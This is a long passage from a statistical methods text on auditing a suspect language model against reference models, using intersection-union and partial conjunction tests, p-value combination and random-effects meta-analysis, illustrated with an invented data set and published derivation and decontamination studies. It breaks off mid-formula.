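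Few auditors would want to defend this test, because it flags a suspect with p-values of 0.07 and 0.08 but clears one with p-values of 0.01 and 0.07, even though the evidence against the second is stronger. Saikali and Berger report that, for independent normal samples, the simple rule is the most powerful of the tests that use the usual t statistics and never let stronger evidence undo a rejection. Their improved tests also assume independence, but contrasts that share a suspect score aren't independent.

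### The verdict on the six invented references

In the invented data set, p_max is the 0.37 from reference 5, so the audit does not flag the suspect.

Reference 6, the mismatched one, does not affect this result, because the largest p-value would be the same whether its z-value were 11.7 or 117. The verdict is a miss if reference 5 is contaminated, but correct if reference 5 is the only good match for an innocent suspect.

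Collecting more probes would not settle which of these is true. If the true contrast with reference 5 is 0.004, as measured, the auditor needs about 22,000 probes for an 80% chance of detecting it. Even then, a difference that small could easily have an innocent cause, and its statistical significance would mostly reflect the large number of probes.

Besides a p-value, the auditor can report a one-sided 95% lower limit for each true contrast, which is the measured contrast minus 1.64 standard errors (about 0.020 here). By the same argument as before, the smallest of the six limits is a valid 95% lower limit for the smallest of the six true contrasts, with no correction needed. With all six references, this limit is 0.004 − 0.020 = −0.016. If the auditor had excluded reference 5 in advance because of its training history, the limit would be 0.032, meaning that the suspect scores at least 0.032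 above every remaining reference. This is more informative than "significant" because a reader can compare 0.032 with the usual differences between clean models.

The grouping of references can also change the verdict. Suppose references 1, 2 and 5 come from one lineage and the auditor averages them first. Their mean contrast is about 0.040, with a standard error no larger than 0.012, so the z-value is at least 3.3 and the audit flags the suspect. This happens because averaging the contaminated reference with its two clean siblings dilutes the effect of the contamination. The resulting claim is slightly weaker, since it is about the average of each lineage rather than every reference. The auditor should fix the grouping before scoring, for the same reason as the exclusions.

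### Tests on derived models

Nikolić and colleagues tried the rule on several hundred real language models in their derivation audits. They gave each model in the audit the same short unfinished sentences and recorded how often its next token matched the suspect's. If μ is the share of prompts on which the suspect agrees with the alleged parent, and μ_i the share on which it agrees with control model i, the contrast is μ − μ_i. They conclude that the suspect derives from the alleged parent only if this contrast is significantly above zero for every control.

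In these audits, a contaminated control is a model that descends from the alleged parent or was trained on very similar data, and so agrees with the suspect too often.

Nikolić and colleagues built two benchmarks from popular models on the Hugging Face platform:

- The first has 10 pretrained models with one to four billion parameters, and 100 models derived from them.
- The second is limited to models with fewer than a billion parameters. It has 57 pretrained models, 383 derived from them, and 148 with no known relation to any other model in the set.

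The controls were all the pretrained models in a benchmark and were not chosen to match the suspect. Precision is the share of accusations that were correct, and recall is the share of true derivations that the test detected.

| Prompts | Precision, first benchmark | Recall, first benchmark | Precision, second benchmark | Recall, second benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
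| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

With 3,000 prompts, recall reached 89% on the first benchmark and 82% on the second, while precision was between 90% and 95%. Repeating the test with five different sets of 1,000 prompts changed the results by only a few percentage points.

By then, recall was close to its limit, because the true parent was the model most similar to the suspect in only 93% of cases on the first benchmark and 89% on the second. In the remaining cases, another model agreed with the suspect more often than its parent did, so the all-references rule could succeed only through a lucky sample. Close siblings are a likely cause. On the second benchmark, pairs of pretrained models gave the same next token on 33% of prompts on average, but GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 Medium did so on 64%. A model fine-tuned from one of them will probably also resemble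 the other.

Choosing better prompts helped more than adding more of them. Nikolić and colleagues drew 64 candidate prompts at a time and kept the one on which the pretrained models' answers varied most. Agreement between the two GPT-2 models fell to 16%, and 500 selected prompts did about as well as 3,000 random ones. But this selection makes the prompts dependent on one another, so the 5% level no longer has a theoretical guarantee.

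Precision falls with more prompts partly because of the innocent similarities mentioned earlier and partly because of how the test chooses a parent. In the main experiments, the test found the pretrained model most similar to the suspect, rather than starting with one alleged parent, and then checked whether that model's agreement with the suspect was significantly higher than every other model's. Some model is always the most similar, even to an unrelated suspect, so with enough prompts the test would report a parent for nearly all 531 suspects on the second benchmark. About 340 of those results would be correct, a precision of roughly 64%. The observed precision of over 90% was possible only because 3,000 prompts are too few to separate many near-ties.

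When Nikolić and colleagues instead named one alleged parent in advance, precision rose to nearly 100% and recall did not change. This setting is more relevant to a dispute between two companies, but the test was easy because the false parents were random choices from the other pretrained models. Accusers in a real dispute would normally name a model that resembles the suspect, and false accusations of that kind should be more common than the benchmark suggests.

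### What happened with only four controls

Nikolić and colleagues also repeated the 3,000-prompt test with smaller random sets of controls, running each benchmark 100 times per set size. With four controls, precision was 55% on the first benchmark and below 10% on the second. They attribute the difference to the variety of the second benchmark, which includes medical and coding models. Four random controls rarely include one that resembles a specialised parent, and without one the baseline of ordinary agreement is too low.

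That explanation fits the rule, since each control can block a false accusation and removing most of them makes accusations easier. But missing controls alone seem unlikely to push precision below 10% when 383 of the 531 suspects had a parent among the pretrained models. If the four sampled models were also the only candidate parents, the true parent of a derived model was available 40% of the time on the first benchmark and 7% of the time on the second, so the test would often name the closest of four wrong models. Those percentages are close to the precision that Nikolić and colleagues observed.

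So the result is weaker evidence about mismatched references than it first appears. It may mostly show that asking which of several models is the parent is risky when the true parent isn't among them. Rawat and colleagues found the same problem in distillation audits. Nikolić and colleagues themselves note that an auditor who deliberately chooses controls from the right domain needs fewer of them.

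### An unnecessary correction

Nikolić and colleagues applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own threshold. With ten controls and a 5% level, the smallest must be at most 0.05/10, the next at most 0.05/9, and so on until the largest, which must be at most 0.05. Their test flags the suspect only if all ten p-values meet their thresholds.

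The claim that the suspect resembles the alleged parent more than every control requires only that the largest p-value be at most 0.05. The intersection-union theorem guarantees that this rule has level 0.05 without a correction for multiple comparisons. Suppose the ten p-values all lie between 0.01 and 0.04. The all-references rule flags the suspect, but the corrected test doesn't, because it also requires the smallest p-value to be at most 0.005. The opposite never happens, so the correction can only lower the power.

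Nikolić and colleagues justify the correction on the grounds that running more tests makes at least one false positive more likely. That is a sound reason if the auditor wants to name the individual controls from which the alleged parent differs. In the invented data set, for example, the correction would let the auditor state that the suspect differs from references 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with at most a 5% chance that any part of the statement is wrong. For the single verdict about all references, the correction guards against a false positive in at least one test, which cannot by itself produce a flag.

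The correction probably did little harm on their benchmarks. The smallest p-value comes from the control least like the parent, and it is usually tiny when the largest is below 0.05. The correction would do more harm in an audit where many controls are about equally similar to the suspect and the evidence against each is moderate.

Their z-test may also have lost power by treating the two agreement rates as if they came from separate samples, although both come from the same prompts. If some prompts are easy for all the models, the two rates rise and fall together, and a paired test on the per-prompt differences would have a smaller standard error.

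### Combining p-values before selecting items

An audit may have to choose among hundreds of texts or questions instead of reaching one verdict about one suspect, and the order of the steps then matters. *Provable Joint Decontamination for Benchmarking Multiple Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and Wei, 2026) studies how to select benchmark questions that none of K models has trained on, so that all K can be tested on the same uncontaminated questions.

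All K models here are under audit, and none is a reference. The null hypothesis is also reversed. For each question and model, the null is that the model did train on the question. A question qualifies only if the auditor can reject this null for every model. A single model that has seen the question should block it, whereas in a reference audit, a contaminated reference blocks the finding unintentionally.

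Liu and colleagues calibrate each test with texts that all the models are known to have trained on. The p-value for a question under one model is

p = (1 + number of calibration texts that score as low as the question or lower) / (1 + number of calibration texts),

where a low score suggests that the model has not seen the text. They take the largest of the K p-values for each question and prove that it is valid with the same argument as above. They then apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for making many selections at once, to these largest values. The aim is to keep the contamination rate, which is the expected share of contaminated questions in the final selection, below a chosen target.

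Liu and colleagues show that making a separate selection for each model and keeping only the questions that appear in all K selections does not keep the contamination rate within the target. They simulated four models and 840 questions. Each model had a 30% chance of having trained on each question, so about 24% of the questions were unseen by all four. The questions common to all four selections had a contamination rate of 36.6% with a target of 10%, and 61.4% with a target of 20%.

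Taking the intersection raises the contaminated share because it removes many good questions but keeps errors from all four selections, as a rough calculation shows. Each model has about 588 unseen questions out of 840. A selection that contains all of these and uses its full 10% error allowance also includes about 65 questions that the model has seen. About a third of those 65 are unseen by the other three models and will pass their tests easily, which leaves about 22 contaminated questions from each selection, or 90 in total. Only about 202 questions are unseen by all four models. The contaminated share is therefore 90 out of 292, or 31%, before counting any question that two or more models have seen.

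An auditor who uses six references to look for suspicious documents could make the same mistake by making six lists, each with a 10% error allowance, and reporting the documents on all six. The intersection-union theorem doesn't cover this procedure, because it limits the chance of error for one verdict, not the share of errors in a list. The auditor should instead take each document's largest p-value across the six references and make one selection from those values.

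### Recovering some of the lost power

Selecting on the largest p-value is safe but often very conservative. If all K models have trained on a question and their p-values are independent, the largest is below t with probability t^K. For four models and t = 0.05, that is about six in a million, far less than the 5% the procedure allows. The gap disappears when only one model has trained on the question, because the other p-values are usually small and the largest behaves like a single p-value. It also disappears when the models' p-values are perfectly correlated.

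Liu and colleagues estimate from the data how much of this gap they can safely use. Largest p-values near one come mainly from contaminated questions, so they use the upper end of the distribution to construct a cautious upper bound on how often a contaminated question would produce a small value. They rescale each largest p-value with this bound before making the selection.

One experiment used 16 copies of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, fine-tuned on different samples of text from arXiv papers. With a 10% contamination target, rescaling raised the share of uncontaminated texts that the method selected from 9.4% to 44.7%. With LLaMA-7B and a different detection score, the share rose from 5.5% to 71.5%. Average contamination stayed within the target in these experiments. Rescaling helped little when the underlying tests were weak. For Pythia-6.9B on a set of Wikipedia texts, with the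 same score as in the first experiment, the share rose only from zero to 0.3%.

The rescaled method also has a weaker guarantee. The simple method based on the largest p-value is valid for samples of any size. The rescaled method is valid only as the number of questions grows, and only if the distribution for contaminated questions has a particular curved shape. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail, for instance if developers made some models unlearn particular texts.

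An auditor who wants a single verdict on one suspect can't use this method, because the audit produces only one largest p-value and the rescaling needs hundreds. An audit of several hundred separate documents would produce enough, but it would test the opposite null hypothesis, so the auditor would have to recheck the assumptions on documents the suspect is known not to have seen.

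## Accepting the signal against any reference, or against a set number

A single contaminated reference can defeat the all-references rule, so an auditor may want a less strict rule. The least strict is the any-reference rule, which requires only one significant contrast. A u-of-K rule lies between the two and requires real differences from at least u of the K references. If u is well chosen, the rule tolerates a few bad references of either kind.

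### The union-intersection test

The any-reference rule tests these hypotheses:

H₀: δ_j ≤ 0 for every reference j

H₁: δ_j > 0 for at least one reference j.

The null hypothesis is now an intersection of K simpler ones, and the auditor rejects it if any of the K tests rejects. *Familial inference* (2022) describes this union-intersection test as the opposite of the intersection-union test and credits it to Roy. Roy called the underlying principle the "Type I method" in *On a Heuristic Method of Test Construction* (1953).

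Unlike the all-references rule, this rule needs a correction for the number of tests. If all the true contrasts are zero and the auditor runs five independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false rejection is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 0.226. With the Bonferroni correction, the auditor runs each of the K tests at α/K, which here is 0.01, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.99⁵, or 0.049. Equivalently, the auditor can multiply the smallest p-value by K and compare the result with α. The correction works under any dependence between the tests, because the chance of at least one false rejection is never more than the sum of the chances for each test.

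The contrasts in an audit all contain the suspect's score, so they are usually positively correlated. If the noise in every model's score is independent and of equal size, any two contrasts have a correlation of 0.5, and the uncorrected false-alarm rate for five tests is about 17%, compared with 22.6% for independent tests. *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives the exact level for each test that keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, which for five tests is 0.0102 if they are independent and 0.05 if they are perfectly correlated. At a correlation of 0.5 it is about 0.013, so using the Bonferroni level of 0.01 loses little power.

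### Why the correction doesn't protect an innocent suspect

The Bonferroni correction protects against chance differences, but the difference between a mismatched reference and the suspect is real. The true contrast is above zero even if the suspect is clean, so H₀ is false and a good test should reject it. In the invented data set, reference 6 has a p-value of about 10⁻³¹. Multiplying this by six gives about 6 × 10⁻³¹, so the any-reference rule would flag the suspect even if the other five contrasts were zero.

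With a milder mismatch, the Bonferroni correction only increases the number of probes needed to produce a false alarm. If a reference differs innocently from the suspect by 0.030, an uncorrected test with 400 probes detects the difference 80% of the time. Correcting for six references lowers this rate to 54%, but it rises above 99% with 1,600 probes.

Ordinary variation between clean models alone can cause this problem. If a clean suspect is exchangeable with six clean references, its true score has a one in seven chance of being the lowest. Otherwise, it is higher than at least one reference's true score, so with unlimited probes the any-reference rule would flag six in seven clean suspects, or 86%.

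Many standard ways of combining p-values are just as sensitive to one extreme comparison. *Admissibility in partial conjunction testing* (Wang and Owen, 2016) compares two sets of five p-values. The first has one value of 10⁻²⁰⁰ and four between 0.4 and 0.7, while the second runs evenly from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁶. The popular Fisher and Stouffer methods both rate the first set as more significant, although its one extreme value could easily come from a flaw in that comparison.

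### How brain imaging confused "any" with "all"

Brain-imaging researchers often look for regions that are active in both task A and task B. Their standard software, SPM, compared the smallest of the test statistics with what would be expected if none of the tasks had any effect. A significant result therefore showed only that at least one task had an effect.

The same calculation can mislead when applied to the six invented references. If the six tests were independent and no true difference existed, all six p-values would fall at or below t with probability t⁶. The test would therefore reject at the 5% level whenever all six are below about 0.61. The largest p-value in the data set is 0.37, which gives 0.37⁶, or about 0.0025. An auditor could easily mistake this for strong evidence that the suspect differs from every reference, even though the contrast with reference 5 is indistinguishable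 from zero.

Nichols, Brett and colleagues (2005), in *Valid Conjunction Inference with the Minimum Statistic*, surveyed published studies and found that researchers very often made this mistake. They showed that a claim about all the tasks requires every comparison to be significant on its own, which is the all-references rule. Their result also covers dependent comparisons, such as A − C and B − C, which share a baseline just as an audit's contrasts share a suspect.

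In *Conjunction revisited*, Friston, Penny and Glaser (2005) accepted that the stricter test was valid but called it very conservative and generally unnecessary. They suggested testing for more than a chosen number of real effects, and setting that number to the number of comparisons that share some uninteresting effect. In an audit, a mismatch corresponds to an uninteresting effect, and the same reasoning leads to the lower limit on u derived below.

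### Requiring at least u references

Benjamini and Heller (2008) developed a general test of this kind, the partial conjunction test. Its null hypothesis is that fewer than u of the K true contrasts are above zero. The auditor carries it out in three steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, p₍₁₎ to p₍K₎.
2. Set aside the u − 1 smallest.
3. Combine the remaining K − u + 1 into one p-value, using a method that is valid for testing whether all of their null hypotheses are true.

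The u − 1 smallest p-values could all come from real differences without making the null hypothesis false, so the evidence has to come from the rest. With the Bonferroni method, the combined p-value is

p(u) = (K − u + 1) × p₍u₎.

For u = 1 this is the corrected any-reference rule, and for u = K it is the largest p-value, as in the all-references rule.

To see why the test has level α, suppose that fewer than u differences are real. Then at least K − u + 1 references have true contrasts of zero or less. Take exactly K − u + 1 of them, which leaves u − 1 other references. The test rejects only if at least u p-values are at or below α/(K − u + 1), so at least one of those p-values must come from the chosen group. The chance of this is at most (K − u + 1) × α/(K − u + 1) = α, whether or not the tests are independent.

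*Interpolation and coherence in multiple testing* (2026) works through the case of two out of three. The auditor doubles the smaller p-value in each of the three pairs, then takes the largest result. If the p-values are 0.001, 0.01 and 0.4, the results are 0.002, 0.002 and 0.02. The largest is 0.02, which is twice the second-smallest p-value, as in the formula.

The six invented references give these results:

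| u | Reference with the u-th smallest p-value | Its p-value | p(u) | 95% lower limit for the u-th largest true contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 9 × 10⁻³² | 6 × 10⁻³¹ | 0.111 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.042 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.033 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.029 |
| 5 | 4 | 7.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.000015 | 0.028 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.37 | 0.37 | −0.016 |

There is very strong evidence that the suspect model differs from at least five references, but almost no evidence that it differs from all six. The last column comes from running the same test against values other than zero. For u = 5, each test runs at level 0.05/2, which corresponds to 1.96 standard errors. The fifth-largest contrast is 0.052, so the limit is 0.052 − 1.96 × 0.012, or 0.028.

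### Why counting significant results is not enough

If an auditor tests every reference at the 5% level and flags the suspect when at least u results are significant, the false alarm rate can exceed 5%. Suppose the auditor uses a 3-of-5 rule and two of the references are badly mismatched. Both of those tests will reject, so one more rejection from the three well-matched references is enough to cause a false alarm. If the true contrasts for those three are zero and their tests are independent, the chance of a false alarm is 1 − 0.95³, or 0.143.

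The Bonferroni partial conjunction test uses 0.05/3 instead of 0.05 in this case, which lowers the false-alarm rate to 0.049. In general, the auditor can still count significant results but must run each test at α/(K − u + 1). With six references, that level is 0.0167 for u = 4 and 0.025 for u = 5.

Chen and colleagues describe a similar rule by Rüger (1978) that multiplies the u-th smallest p-value by K/u. It is valid for testing whether there is any real difference, but not whether there are u of them. In the 3-of-5 example, it would run the tests at level 0.03, and the two mismatched references would raise the false-alarm rate to 8.7%.

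Counting results significant at the 5% level was also standard in language-technology research when Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017) examined the practice in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*. One of their examples was a comparison of two methods for classifying the sentiment of product reviews across 12 settings. One method was significantly better at the 5% level in 10 settings, but the Bonferroni partial conjunction test supported claiming an improvement in only six.

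A u-of-K rule can have more power than the all-references rule, even though it runs each test at a stricter level. Suppose all six references are clean, every true contrast is 0.030 and the tests are independent. The all-references rule then has 27% power, while the 4-of-6 rule has about 64%. If one reference is fully contaminated, power falls to 2% for the all-references rule and 42% for the 4-of-6 rule.

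### Combining p-values from dependent tests

Bonferroni is one of several ways to combine the K − u + 1 largest p-values. The table below gives the formulas for n p-values, and its last column applies each one to the invented data with u = 5, where the two p-values to combine are 0.0000073 and 0.37. Bogomolov (2021), in *Testing partial conjunction hypotheses under dependency, with applications to meta-analysis*, reviews most of these methods and the kinds of dependence under which they remain valid.

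| Method | Combined p-value | When it is valid | Result for u = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | n times the smallest | Any dependence | 0.000015 |
| Hommel | Simes' value times (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) | Any dependence | 0.000022 |
| Twice the average | 2 times the mean | Any dependence | 0.37 |
| Simes | Smallest value of n × p₍i₎ / i | Independence and some forms of positive dependence | 0.000015 |
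| Cauchy | Averages a transformed version of each p-value | Approximately, for correlated normal statistics | 0.000015 |
| Fisher | Compares −2 times the sum of ln p with a chi-square distribution | Independence | 0.000037 |
| Stouffer | Adds the z-values and divides by √n | Independence | 0.0005 |

Fisher's and Stouffer's methods are risky in an audit because they treat the contrasts as independent, although all of them share the suspect's score, so any chance error in that score is counted several times. When all six true contrasts are zero and the correlations between them are 0.5, Stouffer's method at the 5% level rejects 19% of the time. Dror and colleagues simulated 100 comparisons with no real differences, about two thirds of them correlated, and Fisher's method gave at least one false positive in 23.4% of runs, compared with 4.6% for Bonferroni.

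Fisher's method can also support a count that is hard to explain to the accused developer. When Dror and colleagues compared two programs for analysing sentence structure on seven independent data sets, only two differences were significant at the 5% level. Fisher's method supported a claim of at least five, because four of the other five p-values were just below 0.10, but it couldn't identify which five. If the Bonferroni test supports a claim of at least u references, the Holm–Bonferroni correction described earlier always identifies at least u by name.

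All the models run on the same probes, so an auditor can measure the correlation between contrasts directly and still pool their evidence. For u = 5, the auditor averages the two contrasts in each of the 15 pairs of references, tests each average using its own standard error, and takes the largest p-value. Wang and Owen prove that this kind of maximum is valid under any dependence, as long as each group's test is valid.

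In the invented data, the worst pair is references 4 and 5. Their average contrast is 0.028 and its standard error is at most 0.012, so the p-value is at most 0.01. This is significant but far weaker than the Bonferroni result, because averaging combines a clear difference from one reference with almost none from the other. Averaging is more useful when every contrast is modest and none is clear by itself.

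### What conditioning methods gain

Partial conjunction tests are often conservative, meaning that their false-alarm rate is well below α. As with the all-references rule, the rate comes close to α only in the worst case, when u − 1 differences are so large that their tests are certain to reject. Allowing for this case reduces power when the real differences are weak.

*Powerful Partial Conjunction Hypothesis Testing via Conditioning* (Liang, Zhang and Janson, 2024) uses the data to judge how close an audit is to the worst case. Given the u − 1 strongest test statistics, its test calculates how large the remaining ones would typically be if they reflected only noise. It then makes a small adjustment to keep the false-alarm rate below α. In simulations with three hypotheses, the test had almost the same power as an ideal version given the true effects. It had more power than the standard methods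 when the effects were weak and about the same power when they were strong.

The method assumes independent test statistics, and the contrasts in an audit are not independent. The auditor could make them independent by giving each reference its own share of the probes. But splitting 400 probes six ways would raise each standard error from 0.012 to about 0.029, and a single test's power to detect a true contrast of 0.030 would fall from 80% to about 27%. Conditioning is unlikely to recover that much power.

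Other methods gain power by screening many hypotheses at once, which could help an auditor checking thousands of documents, but they also tend to assume independence. Dey, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Testing of Partial Conjunction Hypotheses for Assessing Replicability Across Dependent Studies*, simulated 10,000 hypotheses, each tested in two studies whose results had a correlation of 0.7, and aimed for no more than one false discovery on average. In their example, a screening method that assumed independence made six false discoveries, while their method, e-Filter, made none. In another simulation, with five studies, e-Filter had nearly 20% more power than the Bonferroni test and kept false discoveries within the target at every correlation they tried.

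### Which values of u are safe

The choice of u depends on how many references might be bad, and in what way. Suppose the suspect is clean and at most m references are mismatched, so at most m true contrasts are above zero. If u is at least m + 1, the null hypothesis is true and the false-alarm rate is at most α. If u is m or less, the mismatched references can trigger the rule by themselves, and enough probes will make a false alarm almost certain.

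Now suppose the suspect has the property and at most b references are contaminated badly enough to hide it. (A reference that hides the signal because of an innocent difference in the other direction also counts towards b.) At least K − b true contrasts are above zero, so the rule can detect the property with enough probes if u is at most K − b. With a larger u, the auditor could be waiting for a difference that doesn't exist. The usable range is therefore

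m + 1 ≤ u ≤ K − b,

and it contains at least one value only if m + b is less than K.

Auditors often suspect that some references are bad without knowing in which way. If up to f references could be bad, the auditor has to allow for f mismatched references when the suspect is clean and f contaminated ones when it is not. The range becomes f + 1 ≤ u ≤ K − f, so a safe value exists only if 2f is less than K. With six references, u can be 3 or 4 if up to two could be bad, but no value is safe if up to three could be. With five references and up to two bad ones, only u = 3, a simple majority, works.

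When the auditor can estimate only the chance that each reference is bad, a middle value of u is still the best compromise. The table below assumes six references, each with an independent 10% chance of being mismatched if the suspect is clean, or of being fully contaminated if the suspect is not clean.

| u | Chance that mismatched references alone trigger the rule | Chance that enough uncontaminated references remain |
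|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 11% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 98% |
| 5 | under 0.01% | 89% |
| 6 | under 0.01% | 53% |

These figures leave out random noise, which can add up to 5 percentage points to the false-alarm rate and lowers power when there are few probes.

But bad references often come in groups. If six references come from two lineages of three, one bad lineage means three bad references, and no value of u is safe. If they come from three lineages of two, one bad lineage means two bad references, and u can be 3 or 4. The auditor should therefore work out m and b from the number of lineages that could be bad, rather than treating each model as a separate risk.

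The derivation also counts even a tiny positive innocent difference as a mismatch. Clean models always differ a little, so m is rarely zero and can easily be large. If a clean suspect is exchangeable with six clean references, its true score is higher than at least four of theirs with probability 3/7, so a 4-of-6 rule with unlimited probes would flag it 43% of the time.

To avoid this, the auditor can set a margin in advance, such as 0.020 nats per token, and require the suspect to exceed at least u references by more than that amount. Only innocent differences above the margin then count towards m. In the invented data, the lower limits for u = 4 and u = 5 are 0.029 and 0.028, so the audit would still flag the suspect. However, the audit can no longer detect a property whose effect is smaller than the margin, and a partly contaminated reference is more likely to hide the signal.

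### Fixing u and reporting every value

The auditor should choose u after vetting the references but before scoring them, and record the values of m and b used to choose it. For the six invented references, an auditor who allows for two bad ones can choose u = 3 or u = 4, and 4 gives more protection against a false accusation. With u = 4 the p-value is 0.0000069, and the audit flags the suspect.

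That verdict depends on the assumption about bad references. If reference 5 is the only good match, only u = 6 protects the suspect, and auditors still need the references' training histories, rather than the p-values, to rule that case out.

Brain-imaging researchers have no agreed value of u either. *Partial Conjunction Analysis in Neuroimaging* (Dey, Vesely and Dickhaus, 2025) suggests testing u = 1, 2, 3 and so on instead of choosing one value. *Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"* (Heller, 2011) shows that the last value before the first non-significant result is a valid lower limit for the number of real differences. If the true number is k, the auditor can overstate it only by wrongly rejecting the null hypothesis for u = k + 1, which happens at most 5% of the time, so no further correction is necessary. In the invented data, the auditor can say with 95% confidence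 that the suspect differs from at least five of the six references.

Reporting every value of u also lets readers who disagree about the number of bad references draw their own conclusions. But the auditor still has to choose the threshold for a flag beforehand. An auditor who flags the suspect at whichever u is significant will usually end up with u = 1, and one mismatched reference will be enough for a false accusation.

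The Bonferroni version can give an odd result when all the p-values are borderline. If five references each have a p-value of 0.048, the test for u = 5 is significant at 0.048, but the test for u = 1 gives 0.24. Testing in order would stop at u = 1 and support no claim. Simes' method gives 0.048 for every u, so an auditor who has checked that the contrasts are positively correlated may prefer it. The auditor also has to specify the method in the plan, because choosing it after seeing the p-values can raise the false-alarm rate.

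A very small p(u) is strong evidence about the number of real differences, but it doesn't show how large they are. Wang and Owen illustrate this with two more sets of five p-values. The first has three values of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, one of 0.049 and one of 0.8. The second has four values of 0.048 and one of 0.8. For u = 4, the Bonferroni method ignores the three smallest values in each set, so it gives nearly the same result for both, 0.098 for the first and 0.096 for the second. The auditor should therefore also report the lower limits for the contrasts.

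## Treating the references as a sample of clean models

The all-references, any-reference and u-of-K rules compare the suspect with the particular references in the audit. But an auditor who accuses a suspect usually means that it scores higher than a clean model ordinarily would. To support that broader claim, the auditor can treat the references as a sample from a population of clean models and ask whether the suspect could plausibly come from the same population.

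Random-effects meta-analysis, which medical researchers use to pool trials whose true effects differ, estimates how much the population varies. But its best-known output, the test of the average effect, isn't the test an auditor needs, and an auditor who relies on it will flag many clean suspects.

### The random-effects model

The model splits each contrast into three parts:

d_j = μ + u_j + e_j.

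Here μ is the suspect's true score minus the average true score of clean models. The term u_j is the true contrast with reference j minus μ, and its standard deviation is the between-model spread, τ. The term e_j is the sampling error from using a limited number of probes, and its standard deviation is the standard error, σ_j. The usual version of the model assumes that u_j and e_j are normally distributed.

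The simpler fixed-effect analysis ignores τ. In the invented data, it gives the mean contrast a standard error of 0.012/√6, or 0.0049, and a z-value of 13. That standard error includes the noise from the probes but not the variation between clean models.

The traditional way to estimate τ is the DerSimonian–Laird method. It starts from Cochran's Q, which measures how far the contrasts lie from their weighted mean, d̄_w:

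Q = Σ w_j (d_j − d̄_w)², where w_j = 1/σ_j².

If all the references had the same true score and the errors were independent, Q would average K − 1. The excess over K − 1 gives the estimate

τ̂² = [Q − (K − 1)] / [Σw_j − Σw_j²/Σw_j],

or zero if this is negative. A related quantity, I² = [Q − (K − 1)]/Q, estimates the share of the variation among the contrasts that sampling error does not explain.

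An audit usually runs every reference on the same probes, so the standard errors are about equal and the formula reduces to

τ̂² = s_d² − σ²,

where s_d is the ordinary standard deviation of the K contrasts. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Chapter 10*, of the Cochrane Handbook, the standard manual for medical reviews, warn that different methods can give substantially different estimates of the spread. With equal standard errors, the main methods they discuss all give the same answer unless the estimate is zero.

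The six invented contrasts have a mean of 0.0635 and a standard deviation of 0.0439. The estimate of τ² is therefore 0.00193 − 0.00014 = 0.00179, so τ̂ is about 0.042. Q is 67, compared with an expected 5, and I² is about 93%.

A high I² doesn't necessarily mean the references differ much. If the auditor used four times as many probes and the contrasts stayed the same, I² would rise to 98%, but τ̂ would barely change. τ̂ is more useful for judging a suspect because it is in the same units as the contrasts.

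### An interval for the mean and an interval for a new model

The Hartung–Knapp interval shows how precisely the references determine μ. With equal standard errors, it is

d̄ ± t × s_d/√K,

where t comes from a t-distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. For six references and 95% confidence, t is 2.57 and s_d/√K is 0.018, so the interval runs from 0.017 to 0.110. The traditional DerSimonian–Laird interval uses 1.96 in place of 2.57 and runs from 0.028 to 0.099. It is too narrow because it treats the estimate of τ as exact.

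IntHout, Ioannidis and Borm (2014), in *The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method for random effects meta-analysis is straightforward*, used simulations to compare the traditional and Hartung–Knapp methods at the 5% significance level. With five trials of equal size and true effects that varied, the traditional method gave false positives in 5.7% to 12.7% of analyses, compared with 4.7% to 5.5% for Hartung–Knapp. When one trial was ten times as large as the others, the Hartung–Knapp rate rose as high as 9.9%. An audit avoids that problem if it uses the same probes on every model. The paper also found that, of 315 published medical meta-analyses that were significant under the traditional method, 79 were not significant under Hartung–Knapp.

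A prediction interval estimates where the true contrast with one more clean model would fall. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, proposed the formula

d̄ ± t × √(τ̂² + SE²),

where SE is the standard error of the mean and t has K − 2 degrees of freedom. For the invented data, t is 2.78 and the square root is 0.046, which gives an interval from about −0.06 to 0.19. The current Cochrane formula uses K − 1 degrees of freedom instead, and its interval is slightly narrower, from −0.055 to 0.182. Higgins and colleagues chose K − 2 as a compromise between several proposals.

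The Hartung–Knapp interval lies entirely above zero, so the suspect almost certainly scores higher than the average model in the population these references represent. But the prediction interval includes zero, so another clean model could easily score as high as the suspect.

Medical meta-analyses often show the same pattern. *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* (Noma and Schwarzer, 2026) re-analysed six trials of intravenous iron for heart failure. The average risk ratio was 0.815, with a 95% interval from 0.710 to 0.935, which indicates a benefit. The standard prediction interval ran from 0.584 to 1.136, so the treatment could be useless or harmful in a future trial. In the paper's other example, six studies of blood thinners for preventing stroke, the whole prediction interval indicated a benefit, so a small number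 of studies doesn't always leave such doubt.

### Why a test of the mean flags clean suspects

In a drug trial, μ = 0 means that the drug has no effect on average. In an audit, it means that the suspect scores exactly as high as the average clean model, which hardly any clean model does. A clean suspect is one more draw from the population, so its μ varies around zero with standard deviation τ and is above zero half the time. Adding references makes the average more precise, so the test is more likely to detect this difference even though the suspect is clean.

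The false-alarm rate is easy to calculate if τ is known and sampling error is negligible. A one-sided test of the mean at the 5% level flags the suspect when d̄ exceeds 1.645 × τ/√K. For a clean suspect, d̄ is the difference between one draw and the average of K other draws, so its standard deviation is τ√(1 + 1/K). Dividing the threshold by this standard deviation gives

false-alarm rate = P(Z > 1.645/√(K + 1)),

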